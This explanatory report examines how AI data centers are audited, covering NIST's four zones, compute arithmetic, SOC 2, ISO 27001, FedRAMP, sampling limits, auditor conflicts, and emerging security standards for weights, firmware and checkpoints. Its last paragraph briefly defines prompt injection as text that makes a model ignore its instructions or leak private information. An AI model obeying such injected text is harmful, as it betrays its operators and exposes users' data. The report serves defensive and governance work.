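# Auditing and Enforceable Standards for AI Data Centers

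## What is there to audit in an AI data center?

An AI data center is a building or campus filled with chips designed for AI computation, along with the power, cooling, storage and networks they need. Engineers call these chips accelerators. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. Companies use the data centers to train AI models, which means adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, inside each model, and then to run the trained models for users.

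There are few very large AI data centers. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, counted more than 60 in operation or under construction in July 2026. Their combined capacity was equivalent to about 12 million H100s, the Nvidia GPU that the industry uses as a unit of computing capacity.

An audit is an examination in which someone independent of the examined party collects evidence and compares it with stated requirements. In an ordinary data center, the auditor mostly checks whether customers' data is safe and whether the machines stay on. AI adds another reason for an audit, which is to check AI developers' claims. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* treats computing hardware as one of the most promising places to do this, because advanced AI requires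 it, outsiders can detect and count it, governments can withhold it, and few companies have much of it. Data and algorithms are harder to check because they are easy to copy and hard to see.

### The four zones

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) for comment. The draft divides the computing environment of an AI data center into four zones: computing, storage, access and management. This scheme comes from scientific supercomputers, which AI data centers resemble in many ways.

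The computing zone holds the chips. Each server, or node, contains several, and fast links connect them within and between racks so that thousands can work as one machine. Each chip has its own high-bandwidth memory, packaged beside the processor. While a model trains, this memory holds the weights, batches of training data and the gradients, which are the calculated corrections to the weights. While a finished model answers requests, the memory holds the weights and a cache of intermediate results for the answers in progress.

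The storage zone holds everything that must survive a power cut: raw and processed training data, finished models, and checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of a partly trained model that engineers save so that training can resume after a failure. Someone who steals a checkpoint has the model as it was when the copy was saved. Model weights are also small by data center standards. A model with 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

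Users and administrators connect through the access zone, where an AI gateway routes each user's request to a server that can answer it. Guo and Tomlinson note that security and audit rules often require a log of both requests and answers. Separate machines move datasets in and out. A high-security site can cap the speed of that traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy out a large amount of data.

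Administrators use the management zone to configure machines, set permissions, schedule jobs and watch for faults and intrusions. Much of this happens below the operating system. A server typically contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets an administrator remotely switch the machine off, change its startup settings or update its firmware. It also reports temperature and power draw. Auditors who want to know what a cluster has been doing will look in the management zone for job schedules and power readings, as will intruders who want to alter those records.

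The scheme covers only the computers. Guo and Tomlinson leave the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling plant, the supply chain and the staff to a related effort, so an auditor who works through all four zones will still not have examined the whole site.

### Training and inference

Training a large model is a single job spread across thousands of chips. Each chip processes a share of the data, exchanges gradients with the others over the network, updates the weights and repeats. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) puts the usual length of a leading run at two to four months. Because the chips depend on one another's results, a single failed node can halt the whole job, and in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Still, when Meta trained Llama 3, a GPU failed roughly every three hours, and this reduced efficiency by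 only an estimated 1%.

Inference means running a finished model to answer many small requests from outside. A few chips can handle each request, so a company can spread the work over smaller sites, and a broken server interrupts only the requests it was handling.

Training and inference also look different from outside. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, asked what a company that rents out computing power can observe about its customers. They expected a very large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between nodes and little traffic to the internet. Inference traffic crosses the gateway to the internet all day, and its volume follows demand.

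The contrast is less clear now that developers use finished models to write training material for new ones. The chips doing this work are running inference, but in its guidelines for developers under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) counts it as training compute if the resulting data is not public. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

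A single training run can now also span several data centers, although Heim and colleagues wrote earlier that large systems needed chips in one physical place. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centers in different locations with dedicated fiber-optic cable so that they can train one model. An auditor with access to one campus may therefore see only part of a run.

### Operator, tenant and developer

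The operator runs the data center, the tenant rents capacity in it, and the developer builds the AI model. One company can be all three. Meta, for instance, supplies computing power mostly to itself.

Elsewhere, different companies fill these roles. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a site under construction where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, with a projected capacity of about 5.1 million H100s at the end of 2028. If Oracle also operates the machines, an auditor who examines Oracle once the site is running could find the locks, cameras, firmware updates and barriers between customers all in order. The auditor would still not know which OpenAI employees can download the weights, or what OpenAI is training. An auditor who reviewed only OpenAI's internal access rules would not learn who has a key to the server hall.

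This division is normal in cloud computing. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider usually secures the premises, hardware and network, while the customer is responsible for its own data, staff and user permissions. A landlord can also be involved. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported a deal in which one company owns the campus and another supplies the workloads.

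The parties also have reasons to distrust each other, which Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators have to guard against malicious code that a tenant might run. An operator that showed an auditor everything would reveal other people's secrets, which the system is usually designed to hide even from the operator.

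### Four things an audit can be about

Security is the most familiar subject for an audit. The auditor checks whether unauthorized people could reach the weights, the data or the machines, and tests individual safeguards, called security controls, such as logging every entry to a server hall. NIST's draft is about security and lists many gaps.

A reliability audit covers what happens when something breaks. Auditors look at backup generators, spare cooling capacity, recovery tests and records of past outages.

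Resource use covers electricity, water and heat. The standard measure of electrical overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling and power conversion used no energy. Heim and colleagues mention an EU requirement for data centers to report energy figures if they have at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity, a threshold that any large AI site far exceeds.

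The last thing to audit is what the chips compute: whether they are training or serving a model, for whom, and how much computation has gone into it. Rules about AI models depend on this information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers some of it possible to verify now or soon, including the amount of computing power and its split between training and inference. The methods it lists include audits by people, tamper-resistant software records, statements produced by the hardware, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Heim and colleagues similarly find that a provider's billing records already show how many chips a customer had and for how long, but that the provider cannot see the customer's code or data unless the customer reveals them.

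A good audit result on one subject is weak evidence about another. A site with excellent physical security, no outages and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.1 could still be training a model that its developer has not declared to anyone, and the security would make that training harder to discover.

### Reports, certificates, accreditation and inspections

An audit report is the auditor's written opinion. It normally states what the auditor examined, which dates and requirements the audit covered, and where the organization fell short. A certificate is a much shorter, formal statement that an organization meets a named standard, and it rarely mentions shortcomings. Both have a scope, which may be one building, one service or one of the companies involved, and they provide no evidence about anything outside it.

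In accreditation, a higher body examines an auditing firm and approves it as competent to judge against a particular standard. Heim and colleagues illustrate the difference between these terms with US arms-export rules, which require companies to keep weapons data away from foreign persons. There is no formal certification for cloud providers that store such data. Many providers instead choose an audit by a firm approved under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. They can then show customers an approved auditor's findings, but not a certificate of compliance with the arms rules.

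An inspection is a visit by a public authority with the legal power to enter, look and demand records. A company usually hires its own auditor and agrees the scope of the audit, but an inspector can come uninvited and choose what to examine. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that practical means for random inspections had not been developed under the main US and EU AI rules of the time.

### The example campus

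The example campus is an imaginary data center, with round numbers, for comparing different rules and methods of checking. It has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The computing equipment draws 150 megawatts. The whole site draws 180 megawatts (a PUE of 1.2), and the extra 30 megawatts go mostly to cooling and power conversion.

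An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, the common format for training. At that rate, the campus has the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. That is slightly more than the average site in Epoch AI's count and about a twentieth of what Epoch AI projects for New Mexico.

The amount of computation that a cluster performs follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

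Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. They fall short of the peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for the results of earlier steps. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the typical range in training language models. At 40%, the campus performs 100,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 = 10^20 FLOP per second. It then passes 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^26 in about 11.6 days. Lawmakers have used both totals as thresholds for AI models.

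| Utilization | FLOP per second | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Total in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5×10^19 | 56 hours | 23.1 days | 4.32×10^26 |
| 40% | 10^20 | 28 hours | 11.6 days | 8.64×10^26 |
| 60% | 1.5×10^20 | 19 hours | 7.7 days | 1.30×10^27 |

The European Commission gives developers the same formula for estimating their own training compute and accepts an error of up to 30%. In one of its worked examples, training a language model with a billion weights took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, or 6.5×10^23 FLOP at 50% utilization. The example campus could do that much computation in less than two hours.

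A developer can also estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data. Training most language models takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, which is a word or part of one. Two of the six are used to run the model on the text, and four to calculate corrections to the weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 FLOP from this shortcut and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation. The example campus could do that much computation in four and a half days. The hardware and model-based estimates usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses. The hardware formula is more practical for an auditor because the operator can supply or confirm much of the information it requires, whereas the number of weights and tokens may be among the developer's trade secrets.

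Chips such as the H100 run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. If the example chips behave the same way, a developer who trained in 8-bit at the same utilization would reach each threshold in about half the time on the same chips.

The 8.64×10^26 FLOP that the campus performs in 100 days is also what Heim and colleagues call a budget. A tenant may use it to train one large model, to train ten smaller ones or to answer users' questions. Someone who knows only the number of chips and the dates can calculate an upper limit, which is 2.16×10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 100% utilization. No real run achieves that utilization, so no training done on the campus in that time can have used more than the limit, though a model trained across several sites can.

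## What do ordinary data center audits establish?

Most commercial data centers already undergo regular audits, mainly because customers ask for them. A bank that rents space for its servers wants evidence that strangers cannot reach them and that the power will stay on, and reading an auditor's report is cheaper than sending its own inspectors. The table lists the main schemes. The operator or owner pays for the audit in all of them.

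| Scheme | Subject | Who writes the standard | Who audits | How often | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Safeguards for customers' systems and data | American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) | Licensed accounting firm | Usually every year | Auditor gives a qualified or adverse opinion |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Management of information security | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | Certification firm, normally accredited | Every year, with full renewal every three | Certifier withholds, suspends or withdraws the certificate |
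| Uptime Institute Tiers | Power and cooling | Uptime Institute, a US company | Uptime Institute | After design and after construction | No certificate until the owner fixes the faults |
| TIA-942 | Building, power, cooling and cabling | Telecommunications Industry Association (US) | Approved certification firm | Yearly check, with renewal every three years | No certificate at the rating sought |
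| EN 50600 | The same, plus physical security and energy measurement | CENELEC, a European standards body | Certification firm | Varies by certifier | No certificate for the class sought |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for US federal agencies | US government | Assessor that FedRAMP recognizes | Usually every year | Provider may lose its certification |

### SOC 2 and the client's choice of scope

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) audit uses criteria published by the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether systems handle data completely and correctly). The client chooses which categories to include. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki stressed that SOC 2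 is not a certification, because that would suggest every company had passed the same test. She said it gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. Accountants call this "reasonable assurance", which the Center for Audit Quality (2022) defines as high but not absolute.

In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often a year. According to the University of Southern California's *SOC2 Certification* (2025), the university began preparing for a Type 1 report on its data center in January 2024, had a four-day formal audit that December, and received the report in March 2025.

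Telehouse (2026), a company that rents out data center space, published a Type 1 report on its services as they stood on February 28, 2026. Its auditor, BDO, found the controls suitably designed but expressly gave no opinion on whether they worked. Telehouse had declared four of the security criteria not applicable, including three on logical access, meaning access through software rather than physical entry. This is reasonable for a company whose customers bring their own servers, but a customer who knew only that Telehouse had a SOC 2 report on security might assume that BDO had examined passwords and firewalls.

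Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report for Data Center Services* is a Type 2 report on 18 German data centers for the calendar year 2023. It covers the space itself, physical security, cooling and ventilation, fire protection, and power. The company excluded its network connection products. It also set the standard it was judged by, because a SOC 2 auditor judges controls against the promises a company makes to its customers. Digital Realty had promised "commercially reasonable industry standards for physical security and protection", which is much less demanding than, for example, keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

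The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft merges overlapping criteria and adds points on AI, with comments open until January 15, 2027. If the AICPA approves it, the new version will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027. The AICPA is also consulting on how companies must describe the system under audit, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

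### A Type 2 engagement from scoping to opinion

Suppose the operator of the example campus owns the building and the machines, rents them to one AI developer, and wants a Type 2 report on security and availability for a calendar year.

Management first decides which buildings, systems and services to include, and writes a description of them. Another company may supply part of the service, such as security guards. The Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) notes that management can choose between the "inclusive" method, which brings that company's controls into the examination, and the "carve-out" method, which leaves them out. The description also lists controls that the customer must operate, which the auditor does not test. At the campus, for example, the developer might have to tell the operator when an employee with a badge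 leaves.

Next, management matches its own controls to the AICPA's criteria. A control might require the security office to cancel a badge within a day of its holder's departure. Many operators pay for a readiness assessment at this point to close gaps before the audit.

The auditor confirms its independence and agrees on terms. It then goes through each control with the people who perform it, to find out whether the control would meet the criterion if everyone followed it. A Type 1 examination includes only these steps.

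To test whether the controls worked, the auditor can question staff, watch them, inspect records or repeat a procedure independently. At the campus, they might watch a guard check visitors, read the maintenance records for the backup generators, and compare badge cancellations with the dates on which people left. Answers from staff are the weakest evidence, and the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that rushed examinations may rely on them too heavily. One test may be enough when software applies a rule the same way every time, but the auditor takes a sample when people repeat a task thousands of times.

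Suppose the security office made 2,000 changes to badge permissions during the year, and the auditor picks 25 to test. The office acted on time in 24 cases, but in the other a contractor's badge still worked nine days after the contract ended. The auditor records an exception and investigates whether the badge opened a server hall, whether anyone used it, and whether another safeguard would have stopped them. If the auditor decides that the operator met the criterion anyway, the opinion remains unqualified, or "clean", and the exception appears only in the test results later in the report, where a customer who reads only the opinion will miss it.

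For more serious problems, the auditor has three alternatives from financial auditing. PCAOB's *AS 3105*, a standard from the US regulator of public company auditors, describes them. In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves everything except a stated matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor finds that the subject does not meet the criteria. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion, usually for lack of evidence.

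Management also signs a statement that its description is accurate and that the controls worked. Digital Realty's managers signed theirs "to the best of our knowledge and belief", which they defined as the knowledge of one person, the senior vice president of global operations. The operator then shows the report to customers, usually in confidence. The AICPA does not withdraw anything after a bad opinion, so the consequences depend on customers and their contracts.

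### What a clean sample rules out

If a control fails at a true rate of p, the probability that a random sample of n cases contains no failures is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

Suppose the campus's security office mishandled 5% of its badge changes, or 100 of the 2,000. A sample of 25 changes would include none of the mishandled ones about 28% of the time (0.95^25), and a sample of 60 would include none about 5% of the time.

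An auditor who has found no failures can use the formula in reverse to estimate how high the control's failure rate could be. Auditors conventionally set the probability at 5% and solve for p, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 11.3% for 25 clean cases. If the failure rate were any higher, a sample of 25 would contain no failures less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can rule out higher rates "at 95% confidence", but not lower ones.

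| Clean sample size | Chance of a clean sample if 1% of cases fail | If 5% fail | If 10% fail | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 28% | 7% | Above 11.3% |
| 60 | 55% | 5% | 0.2% | Above 4.9% |
| 300 | 5% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Above 1.0% |

The badge sample contained one failure in 25, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 18% at the same confidence level.

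These figures assume that the auditor chose the cases at random from a complete list and judged each one correctly. The operator usually supplies the list, and it may omit changes that someone made outside the normal system. No sample from the list, however large, will include an omitted change. Good auditors therefore test whether the list is complete, for example by comparing it with the badge system's log.

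Random sampling is also unlikely to catch a single event. If one of the 2,000 changes gave an intruder access to the server halls, a random sample of 25 would have a 1.25% chance of including it, and a sample of 60 would have a 3% chance. A random sample with no problems is therefore weak evidence that no such change occurred. Auditors also have other evidence and can deliberately select suspicious cases, so a skilled auditor might find more than these probabilities suggest.

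### What the opinion supports

A clean Type 2 opinion is good evidence that the controls existed, were designed to suit the operator's promises, and generally worked during the period. It does not rule out a break-in. An intruder may have exploited a weakness that no control addressed, or a control failure in a case the auditor did not sample. Both BDO and Schellman, Digital Realty's auditor, state that people can circumvent controls and that controls can deteriorate after the audit.

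The evidence also goes out of date. Schellman signed its report on March 19, 2024, 79 days after the period ended. If the next year's report took as long, a customer reading the old report just before the new one arrived would be relying on tests of events up to 27 months old.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and its certifiers

An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor examines how an organization manages information security. The organization must identify its risks, decide what to do about each, assign responsibility, check the results and correct failures. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, from staff screening to backup. The organization explains in a "statement of applicability" which controls it uses and why it excludes the others. It also defines the scope, so a certificate may cover only the head office and two of ten data centers.

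The first certification audit has two stages. Auditors read the documents, then visit to interview staff and inspect records. They return each year for a smaller surveillance audit, and the certificate expires after three years unless a fuller audit renews it. A major nonconformity, such as a missing risk assessment, blocks the certificate until the organization corrects it.

The certifiers must themselves meet a standard, ISO/IEC 27006, which covers their auditors' competence and the time they must spend on an audit. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, use it to assess certifiers and sometimes accompany them on audits. Unaccredited firms can also sell certificates, so a careful buyer looks for the accreditation body's mark.

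Certifiers calculate audit time starting from the number of people in scope. Under the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 27006, the first audit of an organization with about 200 people started at 14 auditor-days, which the certifier could adjust for complexity. A campus with 200 staff would have the same starting point whether it held 1,000 chips or 100,000.

Unlike a SOC 2 report, an ISO certificate contains no test results. It shows that a security management system exists and that an outside auditor checked it, but it gives customers little information about how well any particular safeguard works.

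### Reliability schemes

The Uptime Institute grades data centers' power and cooling in four tiers. A Tier I site has the basic equipment, and a Tier II site has some spare components. At Tier III, staff can take any component out of service for maintenance without shutting down the computers. A Tier IV site also keeps running through an unplanned failure of any one component. The institute first certifies the design documents. After construction, its engineers visit and watch the staff switch off equipment to see whether the rest can carry the load. Owners can buy a third certificate for how they run the site.

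TIA-942 also has four levels, but covers more of the building, including its structure and cabling. EN 50600 gives a site separate classes for availability and physical protection, plus a level for how detailed its energy measurements are. A European buyer can therefore find a well-guarded site with modest backup power, or the reverse. The EN 50600 series also defines PUE, the measure of electrical overhead.

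These audits rest on physical demonstrations, so they provide more evidence about the plant than a sample of records could. A design certificate is weaker evidence because builders may depart from the drawings. The tiers do not measure actual uptime, and a Tier II site can run for years without an outage while a Tier IV site fails through an operator's mistake. For AI training, a lower tier may be a sensible way to save money, since a developer can restart an interrupted run from a checkpoint.

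### FedRAMP and its assessors

FedRAMP supervises its auditors more closely than the other schemes do. A cloud provider that wants to sell to US federal agencies must meet security requirements that draw on NIST's catalog. It hires an independent assessor to test whether it meets them, through document reviews, interviews, scans for known software flaws and attempts to break in. FedRAMP and the agencies then review the assessor's work.

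These assessors are traditionally called third-party assessment organizations, or 3PAOs. According to FedRAMP's *3PAO Obligations and Performance Guide*, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA) examines them against ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. A new firm should expect to spend at least a year in A2LA's program before FedRAMP will consider it.

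FedRAMP (2026) rules that took effect in July 2026 require every assessor to pass a surveillance assessment by A2LA each year and a full reassessment every two years. Assessors must also complete at least two FedRAMP assessments every two years, to keep their staff in practice, and may not assess a service within two years of advising on it. If A2LA finds a fault, the assessor has 75 days to correct it before FedRAMP publicly marks the assessor as "in remediation". If FedRAMP revokes an assessor's recognition twice, the assessor can never regain it.

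### When the audited party pays

In all these schemes, the company being examined or the owner of the building pays the auditor. The company can usually hire a different auditor next time, so an auditor who finds many faults may lose the client. Most of the harm from missed faults falls on customers, who had no part in choosing the auditor and may not be able to sue it. BDO accepts no liability to anyone other than Telehouse and its directors unless it agrees to in writing, and tells other readers that they rely on its report at their own risk. The Uptime Institute also benefits when more owners want certification, since it both writes the standard and sells the certification.

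The main protections in SOC 2 are the auditor's license, professional rules on independence, and peer review, in which another accounting firm inspects a sample of the auditor's work. Peer review must take place every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), and a customer can look up a firm's results. Rubbinaccio collected 24,041 peer review records for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026) and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits.

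The conflict has grown as dozens of software vendors have begun helping companies prepare for SOC 2. Their tools can gather evidence automatically, which saves auditors time. But some vendors also refer clients to auditors, promise a finished report within weeks, or sell the software and the audit as one package. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains how these arrangements can compromise an auditor's independence. An auditor who gets most of its clients from one vendor has a reason to keep that vendor happy, and a vendor that sets the fee influences how many hours the auditor can afford to spend.

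In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers to look for signs that SOC 2 audits were mass-produced, such as identical risk assessments and sample sizes for different clients (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*). A single file can look good on its own, so a reviewer who suspects mass production may compare about five engagements by different partners. An auditor that fails the peer review may have to revise its quality system or let an outsider review its finished work.

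### Documented failures and the case for these schemes

The most prominent recent allegations concern Delve, a startup that sells compliance software. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused it of fabricating evidence and drafting auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without real checks (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). The accusations covered both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. IANS Research estimated in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that, if the accusations are accurate, hundreds of companies may hold reports that do not reflect any real testing. Delve denied the accusations, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

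A company can also hold a genuine certificate while its data center has a serious physical weakness. In March 2021, fire destroyed a data center in Strasbourg belonging to the French cloud provider OVHcloud, which held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for several of its services. The fire service later reported that the building had no automatic extinguishing system and no master switch for cutting the power. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organization to consider fire but lets the organization decide what protection the risk justifies. TIA-942 and EN 50600 are more specific about fire protection.

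Neither case shows how often the schemes fail. That would require breach and outage rates for audited sites and similar unaudited ones, which operators seldom publish. Pawlicki believes that most companies hire credible auditors and that most auditors use the new tools properly. She speaks for the body that owns SOC 2, but part of her argument does not depend on trusting that body. She argues that a provider has its own reasons to want working controls, because a breach would lose it money and customers.

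The schemes also suit ordinary commercial risks better than one might expect from the sample sizes. Late badge cancellations and skipped generator tests are common, careless failures, and if a control fails often, a sample of 25 will probably include a failure. Shared criteria let customers compare providers. A customer choosing between Telehouse and Digital Realty can use the same numbered list to see which controls each company relies on, and can ask Telehouse about the four criteria it excluded. Without a common standard, every customer would have to send its own auditors to every provider it considered.

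This defense assumes that the operator and its customers want the same thing. They usually do when the danger is a burglar or a power cut, so the operator has little reason to leave a failure off the list the auditor samples from. But an operator that wanted to conceal something would have a strong reason to omit it from that list.

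## What do ordinary audits miss in AI data centers, and which new standards respond?

An honest operator can pass a SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 audit and still leave its most valuable asset exposed, because those standards were written for other kinds of computing. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, examines how well SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices and several NIST publications fit a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It finds that these widely used standards are effective in traditional data centers but poorly suited to AI training.

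NIST SP 800-239, a July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, examines how AI data centers differ from scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It concludes that AI data centers lack established security standards of their own.

FAI's proposed fix is an overlay. NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, contains general requirements with blanks for details such as how often to run a test. An overlay keeps the catalog's wording, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for one kind of system. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project with members from AI companies, data center firms and government, has published a first version of one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is written for sites that must resist the world's most capable intelligence agencies.

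### Internal traffic

Ordinary network security concentrates on the boundary, where firewalls inspect what enters and leaves (north-south traffic). In a training cluster, most traffic runs between chips inside the building (east-west traffic), and FAI notes that the networks connecting the chips have no inspection points. Much of the traffic between chips uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's operating system, so security software on that system does not detect the transfer.

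If each chip on the example campus can send 400 gigabits per second, a common speed for H100 servers, the chips can together send 5 petabytes every second, or more than 6,000 copies of a model with 405 billion weights. A thief moving one copy between servers would barely change the total. An auditor who asks how the operator monitors its network could receive complete and accurate firewall logs that cover almost none of this traffic.

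Guo and Tomlinson propose watching for unusual patterns in, for example, who uses which machines, which data they open and which processes communicate. They also recommend "zero trust", in which every user, device and program must prove its identity for each request, even from inside the network. Thiergart and colleagues would have the chips encrypt everything they send each other. This prevents someone who taps a cable from reading the data, but it also hides the traffic from the defender's own monitors, so their standard also limits how much data can leave the cluster.

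### The management plane

With eight chips per server, the campus has 12,500 servers, each with its own baseboard management controller. Administrators reach these controllers through a separate network. An intruder who enters that network with a stolen password could install altered firmware on one server, then use the operator's update tools to do the same to thousands more. Guo and Tomlinson cite known controller flaws that leak passwords or allow full remote access.

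Ordinary auditors test administrator access, but a random sample gives an account that controls every server the same weight as one that can only view a dashboard. A compromised management plane can also corrupt the audit, because many of the logs auditors sample come from it.

FAI recommends treating the management plane as "Tier 0", a label for systems whose compromise would give an attacker control of everything else. The operator would isolate the management networks, protect every route to the controllers and vet firmware suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson add that a person should give final approval for critical actions, such as deploying a new model.

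Thiergart and colleagues also try to limit the damage from a compromised server. Under their standard, the AI chip controls whether the rest of the server can read its memory, and even an administrator with full privileges cannot override that control. Current chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on the server's main processor, and commercial chip makers generally do not promise protection against physical attacks.

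### Firmware and suppliers

Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a component. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most serious for AI data centers because it runs with high privileges and changes to it can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing a disk. A tenant who rents a whole server might leave altered firmware behind for the next tenant. An auditor who checks only that the operator updates its operating systems on time would miss the altered firmware.

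Few companies make AI chips and the specialized equipment around them, so it is harder than usual for customers to respond to an insecure product by buying another. FAI notes that having so few suppliers weakens buyers' bargaining position. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that AI data centers also depend on some components from China, and recommends that governments map these dependencies and move production to more trusted places.

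The main technical response is a hardware root of trust, a protected component that checks software before it runs. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips to reject firmware without the manufacturer's digital signature. They also require the buyer to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the chips reject such firmware and that their memory protection works. These tests are useful against outsiders, but the chips would still accept a malicious update signed by the manufacturer.

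The standard adds less on supplier concentration. Six of its nine supply-chain controls are just instructions to apply existing NIST guidance, and it calls for a choice of suppliers only "where feasible".

### Checkpoints

Auditors count frequent backups in several places as a strength for most data, but each backup of a model in training, called a checkpoint, is another copy that could be stolen. A developer that saves a checkpoint every hour creates 2,400 of them in a 100-day run, even if it soon deletes most. An intruder could also alter a checkpoint, and if the run later restarted from it, the changes could carry through to the finished model. FAI found that existing standards do not adequately protect checkpoints against theft or tampering.

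FAI recommends that companies formally define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets. A company that lists only customer records as critical will focus most of its security effort on them. Operators should then restrict access to checkpoint storage as tightly as access to their most privileged systems, and check that nobody has changed the files.

Guo and Tomlinson suggest keeping a history of who opened or changed each version of a model. They also describe a way to restart from checkpoints less often, in which the surviving machines recompute only the lost part of a training step after a failure.

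FAI also wants standard names and response plans for incidents such as stolen weights and poisoned checkpoints. Following these plans may be expensive. If investigators stop the example campus for a day to examine a suspicious checkpoint, 100,000 chips sit idle, so managers will be tempted to keep training during the investigation.

### Point-in-time audits

Guo and Tomlinson criticize traditional audits for taking snapshots of systems that change continually. Developers update models and move data far more often than auditors visit. The criticism is fair for a SOC 2 Type 1 report but applies less to a Type 2 report, which covers a period of time.

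Guo and Tomlinson call for automatic, real-time logging of every contact with data, from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. They also recommend "verification by design", in which builders include monitoring and compliance checks from the start so that the site can report continuously. Thiergart and colleagues ask for continuous checks of hardware attestation (signed statements from the chips about their identity and software), with the results recorded in tamper-evident logs.

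Continuous logging would remove most of the sampling problem, since a program can check 2,000 badge changes as easily as an auditor can check 25. It would still miss changes made outside the logging system. The logging must also keep up with the cluster without slowing it down, which Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge is a considerable engineering challenge.

### Physical and electronic leakage

Electronic equipment emits radio waves and draws power in patterns that depend on the data it processes. A spy with sensitive receivers nearby may be able to recover some of that data. US agencies call this problem and the defenses against it TEMPEST. FAI found that, outside classified sites, data center standards rarely require enough protection against such emissions. It also warns that well-resourced attackers may target the control systems for power and cooling.

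Thiergart and colleagues require shielding around the whole secure area and a second layer around the racks that hold the most sensitive models. The racks must weaken radio signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. According to a workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the task force has also presented AI705, an overlay for secure work areas and emissions.

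Shielding matters mainly to developers who expect a foreign intelligence service to put people and equipment near their buildings, since a criminal gang would usually find it easier to use a stolen password.

### What changes for inference

FAI's analysis concentrates on training. A site that serves the public must also accept requests from strangers, which exposes it to distillation attacks. In a distillation attack, someone sends a model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers, gaining some of the original model's abilities without access to its weights. Each request may come from a paying customer with a valid password, so the site could pass all of an auditor's tests of access controls while the attack continued.

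Guo and Tomlinson describe other attacks on inference. Prompt injection uses malicious text to make a model ignore its instructions or reveal private information. Attackers can also overload a service with requests that take unusually long to compute. If customers share a chip and the operator does not clear the chip's memory properly, one customer may be able to read data another left behind.

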